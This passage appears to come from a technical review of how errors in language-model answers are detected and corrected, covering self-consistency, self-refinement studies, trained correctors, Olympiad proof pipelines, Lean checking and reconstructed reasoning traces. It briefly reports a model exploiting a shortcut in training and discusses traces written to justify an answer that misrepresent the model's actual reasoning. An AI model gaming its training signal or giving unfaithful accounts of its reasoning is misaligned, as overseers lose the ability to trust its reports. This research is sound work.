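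The results for agents fit this account. TIPS improved accuracy in finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average across three models, to at most 49.1%. On HotpotQA, two models gained 0.8 points each and the third lost 3.2. The method can also fail in mathematics. One weaker model kept getting better at predicting answers while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut.

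A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare a learner that receives a reward for each step with one that receives only the total. They prove that the second learner needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, if the training data adequately covers the steps the final system will take. In their bound for estimating rewards from totals, the data needed grows with the cube of the number of steps, other things being equal.

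The learner can do this because it sees every step, even though it sees no step rewards. The problem is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but give only the total. With enough receipts and enough overlap between them, one can estimate the individual prices. Under answer-only access, the learner doesn't see the steps, so the theorem doesn't apply.

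## Can errors be found and fixed from the final answer alone?

A user who sees only final answers can detect some errors by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. This works when the mistakes vary between attempts. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the user needs evidence from outside the model.

Simply asking a model to review its answer often leads it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Models revise much better when feedback states exactly what is wrong with the answer, even if it doesn't identify the step that caused the error.

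### Comparing repeated answers

The simplest method, self-consistency, is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one response to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine.

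Other methods use agreement to detect errors. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses and estimates how much they agree. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains that this approach assumes facts the model has learned stay the same across responses, while invented ones vary.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, so "Trieste" and "Trieste, Italy" count as one answer. If the answers fall into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

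H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the generator answers the question about *The Ninth Ferry* ten times and gives "Trieste" six times, "Szeged" three times and "Vienna" once. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3 bits. That is high enough to cast doubt on the answer, although a majority vote would still return "Trieste". An occasional misreading of the document could produce this mixture. But if the retriever returns the 1994 film every time, all ten answers may be "Trieste", in which case the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe.

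### Errors that the model repeats

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) measured how often checking whether a model's answers agree fails to catch errors. It tested four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on factual questions from three datasets and sampled three answers to each question. When all three answers were wrong, the paper called the error a "Ghost" if most of them agreed and "Flickering" if they didn't. In one Ghost error, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. In a Flickering error, a model gave different wrong answers for who composed *The Mission*, including James Horner and The Doors, instead of Ennio Morricone.

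The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghost errors.

Much of this gap follows from the definition of a Ghost error as one with high agreement. Darshan and colleagues therefore also compared the wording and meaning of the full responses. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in every combination of model and dataset. The scores below 0.5 probably arise because the study counts a question as correct if any of the three samples is right, so the "correct" group includes questions on which the samples disagreed.

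Ghost errors made up 59% to 77% of the errors in three of the models, but only 16% to 30% in the fourth, Dream. These models are small, and the share could be quite different in a frontier reasoning model. But Luan and colleagues found that agents often repeat their failures on web tasks.

A second model can expose some of the repeated errors. Dream and another model, LLaDA, both failed on 347 questions. LLaDA mostly repeated its wrong answer on 248 of these, and Dream's answers varied on 181 of those 248. A user who compared the two models would therefore often have seen them disagree. This is partly because Dream repeats its answers less often. Two models can also make the same mistake.

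The generation process also contains some evidence of repeated errors. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a text over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. When the researchers gave a detector the record of when each word of the answer settled and how confident the model was, its AUC for Ghost errors rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. That record came from a single run, but a user who can see only the final answer wouldn't have it.

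*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) similarly criticizes semantic entropy for treating a consistently repeated error as a sign that the answer is true, because the method depends on disagreement between answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests checking the answer against external knowledge to catch errors that persist however the user phrases the question.

### Solving the problem again

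A critic can also check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. *S²R* (2025) compares this method with asking a model to confirm an existing answer, on MATH500 problems. With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, solving the problem again gave the right verdict 80.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for asking for confirmation.

The advantage came from fewer false alarms. On first attempts, the critic that re-solved the problem rejected 12.7% of right answers, compared with 22.7% for the critic asked to confirm the answer. But the re-solving critic caught fewer wrong answers, 67.0% against 78.2%. Re-solving needs only the question and the answer, so it suits a model with hidden reasoning. But if the critic is the same model that gave the answer, it may well repeat the original mistake.

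### Early tests of self-correction

Researchers in 2023 hoped that a model could improve its answers just by reviewing them. Huang and colleagues tested this with three prompts that had the model answer a question, review its response for problems, and answer again in light of the review. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

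| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Using the answer key to decide when to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Unaided review lowered accuracy in all four rows. The last column explains why earlier papers had reported gains. Their experiments used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. In a multiple-choice test, this also lets the model keep guessing until it finds the right option.

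GPT-3.5 did especially badly on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it toward one of those options. They tried other review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and accuracy still fell.

On GSM8K, having several copies of a model criticize each other was also less accurate than taking a simple vote among independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote reached 88.2%.

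These models could read their own written reasoning during the review. A critic with answer-only access would have even less to go on.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only feedback from their own prompts. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to checking, such as those where the answer is a list whose items the model can verify separately. They identified feedback as the bottleneck and found that correction works well when reliable feedback comes from outside the model.

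### Feedback from tools and checklists

CRITIC, a method by Gou and colleagues that is separate from CRITIC-R1, bases its critiques on the results of tools, including a code interpreter and web search. Its tasks include math problems and HotpotQA. Kamoi and colleagues list CRITIC among the methods that use outside information, and the version without tools among the negative results. CRITIC's gains seem to have come from the tools rather than from criticizing alone.

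Tools like these can work from the answer alone. A test suite runs a finished program without any record of how the model wrote it. Likewise, looking up the 1958 film would show that "Trieste" is wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues warn that some of these comparisons are unfair. If a system uses web search only to correct an answer, the gain may only mean that the model should have searched before answering. They consider code interpreters a fairer case, since a model can't easily use one to improve its first attempt.

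*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares refinement with and without guidance on 34 models. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and mathematics, and each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Without guidance, the model decides whether to keep revising. With guidance, it is given the criteria its last response failed. GPT-4.1 judges the responses, and each model gets up to five turns.

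Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and ended at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. The commercial reasoning models ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and most of the other large models passed 90%. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 28.7 points, so models also differ in how well they use feedback.

The checklist describes faults in the response but not where the model's hidden reasoning went wrong. A strong model can evidently repair its work from that alone. But the researchers based most of the checklists on reference answers, so the guidance can reveal much of the solution. The near-perfect scores show that the models could follow precise corrections, which a real critic would first have to find.

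Unaided refinement sometimes helps. RefineBench also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to AIME 2024 problems, although it gained only 0.8 points on the paper's own benchmark. Some models also made real progress on the law questions.

The form of the feedback also matters. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write criteria for a particular answer, then score the answer, explain the score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. In one version, 73.5% of the rewritten answers were better than the originals, compared with 62.4% for a version trained only to rewrite.

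This is weak evidence about correctness. GPT-5 wrote the training examples and also judged each rewrite, using a single criterion that could be clarity instead of accuracy. The answers also contained written reasoning, so the critic had more information than it would have from final answers alone.

### How reasoning models respond to criticism

Reasoning models can still change correct answers to wrong ones when they review them. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested one round of several correction methods on puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two editions of AIME. With Self-Refine, mean accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o.

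Their own method, Self-Thought, has the model analyze the task instead of criticizing the answer. The model lists the variables and constraints and describes the general type of problem. It then uses this description to write a new solution. Mean accuracy rose to 78% for o3-mini, 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-4o.

Self-Thought might suit models with hidden reasoning, since its description is mostly about the question. The experiments don't test this directly, because the model also sees its earlier response. With a competing checklist method, o3-mini's score on a number puzzle fell from 86.7% to exactly zero, which looks more like a formatting failure than bad criticism.

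In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user challenges an answer without providing new information. On TRQA, a set of biomedical questions, Qwen3-max changed 4.65% of its answers from wrong to right and 6.98% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. The percentages fit a test of 172 questions, with 8 answers corrected and 12 made wrong, so the drop could be due to chance. On chemistry and earth science questions, the same model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

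ReCrit trains models to respond better to such challenges. The reward is 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1.0 for abandoning a right answer. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three subjects.

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Reward for a right final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 |
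| Full ReCrit | 13.5 | 4.6 |

Rewarding correct final answers made the model change its answers more often, but didn't improve its choice of when to change them. Full ReCrit corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. Part of its gain came from an extra model that chooses the final answer after the exchange. ReCrit requires training the generator, so the provider of a closed model could use it, but a customer couldn't.

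### When another round of refinement helps

Refinement, like backtracking, can lower accuracy when most answers are already right. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe this with a model in which every answer is in one of two states, correct or incorrect. Let A be the current accuracy, b the share of right answers that a round breaks, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy after the round is

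A′ = (1 − b)A + f(1 − A)

Suppose a round of correction makes 5% of right answers wrong and fixes 15% of wrong ones. A generator that starts at 80% accuracy loses 4 points and gains 3, ending at 79%. One that starts at 60% loses 3 points and gains 6, ending at 63%.

| Rounds | Starting at 80% | Starting at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.0% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 67.3% |
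| 5 | 76.6% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 75.5% | 73.4% |

To find when to stop, subtract A from both sides:

A′ − A = f(1 − A) − bA

The change is positive only when

f/b > A/(1 − A), which is the same as A < f/(f + b)

In the example, f/(f + b) is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. Refinement raises accuracy that starts below this level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit and show that the distance from it is multiplied by 1 − f − b each round, here 0.8. They call the limit an upper bound, but a generator's accuracy can start above it and fall toward it.

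The formula, applied to the results of Wan and colleagues, shows that eventual accuracy depends heavily on the refinement method. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, DeepSeek-R1 started at 84.7% accuracy. Self-Refine fixed about 33% of its wrong answers but broke 45% of the right ones, so at those rates accuracy would eventually settle at about 43%. Self-Thought fixed 80% and broke 13%, which gives a limit of about 86%, so even with this method further rounds would add almost nothing.

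The condition is hardest to meet for accurate models. At 95% accuracy, A/(1 − A) is 19, so a model that fixes 10% of its wrong answers can break only about 0.5% of its right ones before its accuracy falls. Liu and Meng found a similar boundary in tests of seven models on math and general reasoning, where models that broke fewer than 0.5% of their right answers avoided a loss. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 was among the models that got worse.

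Repeated refinement lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 6.2 points, as the model changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones in each round. When the prompt made it verify its answer before revising, it stopped making those changes, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead. The new prompt didn't make the model much better at fixing errors. Liu and Meng think that improvement probably requires training.

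### Limits of the two-state model

The formula treats b and f as constants. Yang and colleagues tested eight models and found that the formula predicted accuracy well over five rounds under this assumption. In each round, they asked the question again and gave the model only its latest answer.

Other experiments suggest the rates get worse over repeated rounds of correction. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models become less able to recognize a right answer the longer it stays in the correction loop. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy usually levels off after one or two rounds, and that open-ended answers become more likely to change from right to wrong as revisions accumulate.

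The rate of fixes can also fall because the first rounds fix the easy questions and leave the hard ones. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of program repair by models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. The first round's fix rate may therefore overestimate the rate in later rounds.

A user also can't calculate b and f without knowing which answers are right. A developer would first need to run one round of refinement on a set of similar questions with known answers.

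### Refining only the doubtful answers

Detection can improve refinement by leaving most right answers alone. Suppose a detector flags a share r of wrong answers and raises false alarms on a share a of right ones. If refinement fixes a share g of the flagged wrong answers and breaks a share h of the flagged right ones, then

f = r · g and b = a · h

If a generator is 80% accurate and a refinement step fixes 30% of the wrong answers it receives but breaks 40% of the right ones, refining every answer would gain 6 points of accuracy and lose 32. With a detector that flags 40% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones, refining only the flagged answers would gain 2.4 points and lose 1.6, a net gain of 0.8. CRITIC-R1 improved in a similar way when training reduced its false alarms.

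Disagreement between repeated answers could reveal errors without access to the steps. But this method would miss errors that the model repeats across answers, which limits the share of wrong answers it can flag.

### Training a separate corrector

A developer who can't train a closed model can train a smaller model to correct its output. *Learning to Correct for QA Reasoning with Black-box LLMs* (Kim, Kim and Yang, 2024) describes CoBB, a method that does this for models whose token probabilities are hidden. The corrector, based on the open model Mistral-7B, reads the question and the closed model's reasoning, then writes an improved version.

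To build the training data, the researchers collected ten solutions to each question, five from GPT-3.5 and five from Mistral. They paired solutions that reached the right final answer with solutions that didn't. If every solution was wrong, they gave the model the right answer and had it write a supporting argument. If every solution was right, they used a solution to another question as the wrong one.

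Six right solutions and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, many of them redundant. CoBB keeps only as many pairs as there are wrong solutions, in this case four. For each pair, it calculates how much more likely the corrector finds the right solution than the wrong one. It then looks for a small set of pairs whose differences have nearly the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the full set, by minimizing

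d = (μ − μ_sub)² + (σ − σ_sub)²

Checking every possible subset would take too long, so a genetic algorithm draws random subsets and keeps the best one it finds in 1,000 rounds.

Training then makes the right solution more likely and the wrong one less likely. If x is the question together with one of the two solutions, y⁺ the right solution and y⁻ the wrong one, the corrector π minimizes

L = −log π(y⁺ | x) − 0.1 · log σ( log [ odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x) ] )

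Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The odds of a solution are its probability divided by one minus that probability. Because x sometimes contains the right solution, the corrector also learns to leave correct solutions unchanged.

The second term matters more than the choice of pairs. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 74.9% without either feature, 86.6% with the second term and random pairs, and 88.0% with both. The table compares CoBB's percentage scores with those of the closed model and a Mistral-7B trained to answer the questions directly.

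| Question set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 corrected by CoBB | Mistral-7B trained to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 70.9 | 74.9 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.3 | 78.6 | 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.4 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| ScienceQA | 81.2 | 88.0 | 85.5 |

CoBB improved GPT-3.5 on all four datasets, by 6.2 points on average. But on ScienceQA, the trained Mistral beat GPT-3.5 on its own, so much of the gain there may come from what the corrector learned about the subject rather than from an ability to find mistakes. On GSM8K, Mistral alone did far worse than GPT-3.5, so the corrector must have relied on GPT-3.5's output.

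On ScienceQA, CoBB kept 92.2% of GPT-3.5's right answers and fixed 69.7% of the wrong ones. Under the two-state model, a corrector with those rates would raise a generator's accuracy if it started below about 90% and lower it if it started higher. When Kim and colleagues applied the corrector to other models, it similarly lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.9% to 81.7%, although it improved that model's results on the other three datasets.

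To train the corrector, a developer also needs questions with known answers and a strong enough open model. When the corrector was built on Llama-2-7B instead of Mistral, the corrected answers were less accurate than GPT-3.5's original answers.

CoBB only partly fits the answer-only setting, because its input includes the closed model's written reasoning. The results don't show how much that reasoning contributed. A corrector given only GPT-3.5's answers could have scored 76.3% on GSM8K by copying them, 2.3 points less than CoBB. GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning because the prompt included worked examples, so CoBB depends on a closed model that will also write out its reasoning.

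## Can the steps be written into the answer or reconstructed from it?

A developer who can't see a closed model's reasoning can ask for a complete solution instead of just the final answer, and a critic can then check that solution step by step. This works well in mathematics, where closed models have found and repaired errors in their own Olympiad proofs.

The developer can also give a second model only the answer and have it write steps that might have led to it. These steps can't reliably show where the closed model went wrong, even if they look like a reasoning trace, because different mistakes can produce the same answer.

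### Critiquing only the written solution

When a provider hides the reasoning trace, the solution the model writes for the reader is still visible. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction loop that critiques only this solution.

The model first answers a question Q with a trace T₀ and a solution S₀. The loop discards the trace and gives the model the question and the solution. The model then writes a critique C₁, a new trace T₁ and a new solution S₁. In round n, this is

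(Q, Sₙ₋₁) → (Cₙ, Tₙ, Sₙ)

Each critique analyzes the solution, suggests improvements and ends with a verdict. The loop stops when the verdict is "correct" or after a fixed number of rounds. Xu and colleagues discard the traces because several would not fit in the model's input, and they assume the solution usually contains everything essential.

Models didn't critique their own solutions well without training. The researchers prompted two open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to critique their own solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model never produced an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 8.5% of cases. To count as informative, a critique apparently only had to judge whether the earlier solution was right. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one.

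The researchers then trained both models on 1,730 examples, a mix of ordinary solutions and critiques with corrections. The model that wrote the critiques was told whether each answer was right, and the researchers kept a correction only if it reached the right answer. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model size | Original model | Trained on the same problems without critiques | Trained with critiques, first answer | After one round of critique |
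| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 56.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| 32 billion | 72.1 | 74.6 | 77.7 | 79.8 |

The smaller model's gain came almost entirely from the critique, and two more rounds raised its accuracy to about 66%. The larger model gained 5.6 points from training before it had critiqued anything, and the critique added only 2.1. On AIME 2025, the larger model improved from 54.4% to 68.6%, but training on the same problems without critiques had already brought it to 60.4%.

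The smaller model's first answer took 13,500 tokens on average, and three rounds of critique brought the total to 24,900. The added 11,400 tokens are nearly enough for a second attempt from scratch, but the main results don't include a vote among repeated answers that uses the same number of tokens.

A customer can't train a closed model this way. But writing the critique requires only the question and the visible solution, so a developer could train a separate critic to do it, as REFINER did for GPT-3.5.

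### Correcting Olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran a similar loop on three closed models without training any of them. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. In each run, one model played every role:

1. The model writes a proof. The prompt warns that a right answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and that an honest partial result is better than a guess.
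2. The model reviews and improves its proof.
3. A verifier prompt has the model check each step and write a bug report. The report quotes the passage where each problem occurs.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the proof, which then goes back to the verifier.
6. The pipeline accepts the proof if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious problems persist.

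The second step helps partly because it allows more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft.

The bug report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as another case of the proof. After a gap, it treats the claim as true and continues. The report therefore shows which parts of the proof the model can keep, much as error localization does for a trajectory.

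Each of the three models solved 5 of the 6 problems with the pipeline. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, had previously let each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one. GPT-5 scored 38.1% that way, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline repeatedly and don't say how many runs each proof took, so the two methods may have used very different amounts of computing time.

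MathArena later ran the published code on a university competition held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% alone. This is better evidence than the Olympiad result, because an outside group ran the test on new problems.

Repeated checking probably explains part of the pipeline's success, which may seem surprising because the verifiers in the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues found the first error in only about a quarter of flawed solutions. If a verifier misses a fatal flaw 20% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that five checks all miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Repeated checking also raises more false alarms. A verifier that wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. In this pipeline, a false alarm usually leads to another revision, which is much less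 harmful than losing a right answer.

The misses won't be fully independent when the same model writes and checks the proof. All three models failed on Problem 6, which involves covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's accuracy, but they report from experience that it rarely missed critical errors and sometimes flagged trivial gaps.

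Later systems developed the same idea. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), DeepSeekMath-V2 has a trained generator, a trained verifier and a third model called a meta-verifier. Aletheia, a research agent based on Gemini Deep Think, has separate components for generating, verifying and revising, and it extended the approach from Olympiad problems to research mathematics. Nomos, however, achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, a university competition, without refinement based on feedback. It generated solutions in parallel, scored them and consolidated them.

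### Proofs that a program can check

A model can also write its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. That software then serves as the critic, checking the last step as strictly as the first and rejecting gaps even when they look plausible. If a step fails, Lean identifies the line, and the model can try to repair it.

According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the startup Axiom's system, AxiomProver, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step. Any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can verify their own results in a similar way by following the instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

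In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

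for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

A statement can also be true but weaker than the one in the paper. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI didn't claim that the code covered the main results.

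For advanced mathematics, checking the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement's definitions take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the Xena post reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

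Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile it, and succeeding only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Still, comparing a statement with its formal version is usually much less work than checking a long proof by hand. The method suits mathematics and some kinds of software, where the rules for a valid step are exact. Lean can't determine where a film director was born, and although a program could check that the conclusion follows from the stated facts, the facts would have to come from documents.

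### An argument or a record

A written proof gives a critic the argument that the answer is right, which it needs to check or correct the answer. To find out what happened during the run, the critic also needs the trajectory, the record of how the model produced the answer.

The Olympiad pipeline's prompt tells the model to leave failed attempts and alternative approaches out of the final proof, since the verifier doesn't need them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* describes a release in which every result came with both a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the reasoning. The certificate is enough to check the theorem, even if the walkthrough differs from what the model did.

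An argument can help with *The Ninth Ferry* too. Suppose the developer asks for the director's name and the reason for each claim. In the wrong-film case, the model might write that Tomas Breen directed the 1958 film and was born in Trieste. In the misread-document case, it might write that Ilse Varga directed the film and was born in Trieste. A critic with access to reliable documents would find that the first answer names the wrong director and the second gives the wrong birthplace. It could then send back the right correction without seeing the searches.

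The critic still couldn't determine why the model named Breen. The retriever may have returned the wrong film, or the model may have recalled a fact incorrectly. The cause matters to a developer deciding whether to repair the retriever, though not to a user who only wants the right city.

| Task | What the critic needs |
| --- | --- |
| Check a theorem | A complete proof |
| Correct a false claim in an answer | The claims and evidence to check them against |
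| Decide whether the retriever or the generator failed | A record of the searches and documents |
| Resume a run from its last sound step | A record, and control over where the model resumes |

A model can also write an argument that has little to do with its actual reasoning. This doesn't make a proof any worse, but a critic would be wrong to treat the argument as a record of how the model reached its answer.

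### How RECAST reconstructs the steps

RECAST, the system that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, produces something that looks like a record when the closed model returns only an answer. Its purpose is to make training data for smaller models, and it has five stages:

1. It sends questions to the closed model and collects the answers.
2. A second model, the decoder, reads each question and answer and writes an account of how the problem was solved.
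3. A third model, the cleaner, removes remarks about the task and early announcements of the answer.
4. The system extracts the final answer, or takes it from the dataset's answer key if there is one.
5. It assembles the training data and checks it for duplicates, wrong lengths and leaked test questions.

The decoder writes in the first person, as if it were the closed model. It is prompted to explain how "I" understood the problem, which approaches "I" considered and why "I" abandoned one of them. Unless the answer mentions abandoned approaches, the decoder has to invent them.

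The length rule may lead the decoder to invent more. By default, the account must be at least as long as the closed model's answer, and the system prompts the decoder to expand anything shorter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to padding.

RECAST usually works from more than a bare answer, because it first prompts the closed model for a more detailed response using one of six patterns, such as a teacher and a student working through a problem. This is the first substitute, asking for written steps, and it supplies much of the material for the second, reconstructing steps from the answer. Wang and colleagues note that the reconstruction depends more on the decoder's own assumptions when the answer is terse. If the answer is just "Trieste", the decoder has to supply nearly all of the steps itself.

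They call the reconstructed trace a "proxy" and don't claim that it matches the hidden reasoning. They use "auditable" to mean organized, self-contained and free of certain artifacts, and state that an auditable trace can still be a justification made up afterward.

Wang and colleagues' validation covered a single MATH-500 problem, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the closed model. The decoder wrote 1,297 tokens, above the minimum of 938, and the trace passed the automatic checks. They present this only as a test that the software runs. They also report successful examples with GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, but give no measurements for them.

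None of this tests error localization. When preparing training data, RECAST discards traces whose final answer disagrees with the reference. That is sensible for training, but it removes the failed traces in which a critic would need to find the errors.

### Why an answer doesn't determine its steps

A critic given only the answer can't distinguish between the two failed trajectories for *The Ninth Ferry*. A decoder given only the answer can't either, so it can't adapt its reconstruction to the failure that actually occurred.

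Bayes' rule shows how much the answer can reveal. Let M be the misread document, W the wrong film and a the answer. Then

P(M | a) / P(W | a) = [P(M) / P(W)] × [P(a | M) / P(a | W)]

Both mistakes always lead to "Trieste", so the last ratio is 1 and seeing the answer doesn't change the odds. Suppose the generator misreads the document in 6% of its runs and gets the wrong film in 4%. Among the runs that end in "Trieste" through one of these mistakes, 60% are misreadings. Guessing a misreading every time would be right for 60% of these runs, and no reconstruction from the answer alone can do better on average.

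Some wrong answers are more informative. If Breen had been born in Genoa, the answer "Genoa" would point strongly to the wrong film. A detailed answer could narrow the possibilities further by naming the director. Reconstruction can therefore sometimes produce a good guess, but the information comes from the answer and from knowledge of common mistakes, so writing the guess out as a long trace adds no information.

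A wrong guess about which step failed can lead to the wrong repair, since rereading the documents fixes a misreading but not a bad search. Restarting from the search could fix either failure, but it repeats sound steps if the search was fine. With only the answer, the developer has no saved steps to return to, so either repair means rerunning the whole task with a hint.

### Justifying a wrong answer

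A decoder can't explain the wrong answer "Trieste" by reasoning correctly from the right documents, because that would lead to Szeged. It has to introduce a mistake, assert something without support or hide where the argument fails. A critic that then locates the mistake has found the decoder's error, which may not be the closed model's.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how seeing the answer changes what a model writes. The researchers gave a model 935 mathematics problems, once without the answers and once with the right answers and an instruction to write reasoning that reached them. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 26.6% of cases when the model had not been given it, and in 47.4% when it had.

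The researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer, then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on ordinary reasoning and another on reasoning written toward a known answer. The first copy scored 95.1% on MATH-500 and the second scored 78.9%. Checking the final answers couldn't have detected the difference between the two training sets, since the answers in both were right.

Most of the harm came from telling the model to reach the answer rather than from showing it the answer. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the trained model scored 93.7% or 94.3%, depending on the wording. Telling the model to derive the result first and only then state the answer gave 90.7%. Lee and colleagues showed the model only right answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it would disguise a wrong one. It does show that telling a model to justify an answer can change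 the reasoning in ways that can't be detected by checking the result.

Telling the decoder to hide the answer until the end doesn't solve this. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer A steers the writing of a trace. At each word, they compared the model's uncertainty H about what comes next with and without the answer in its input, then averaged the difference over the trace:

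average of [H(next word | Q, text so far) − H(next word | Q, A, text so far)]

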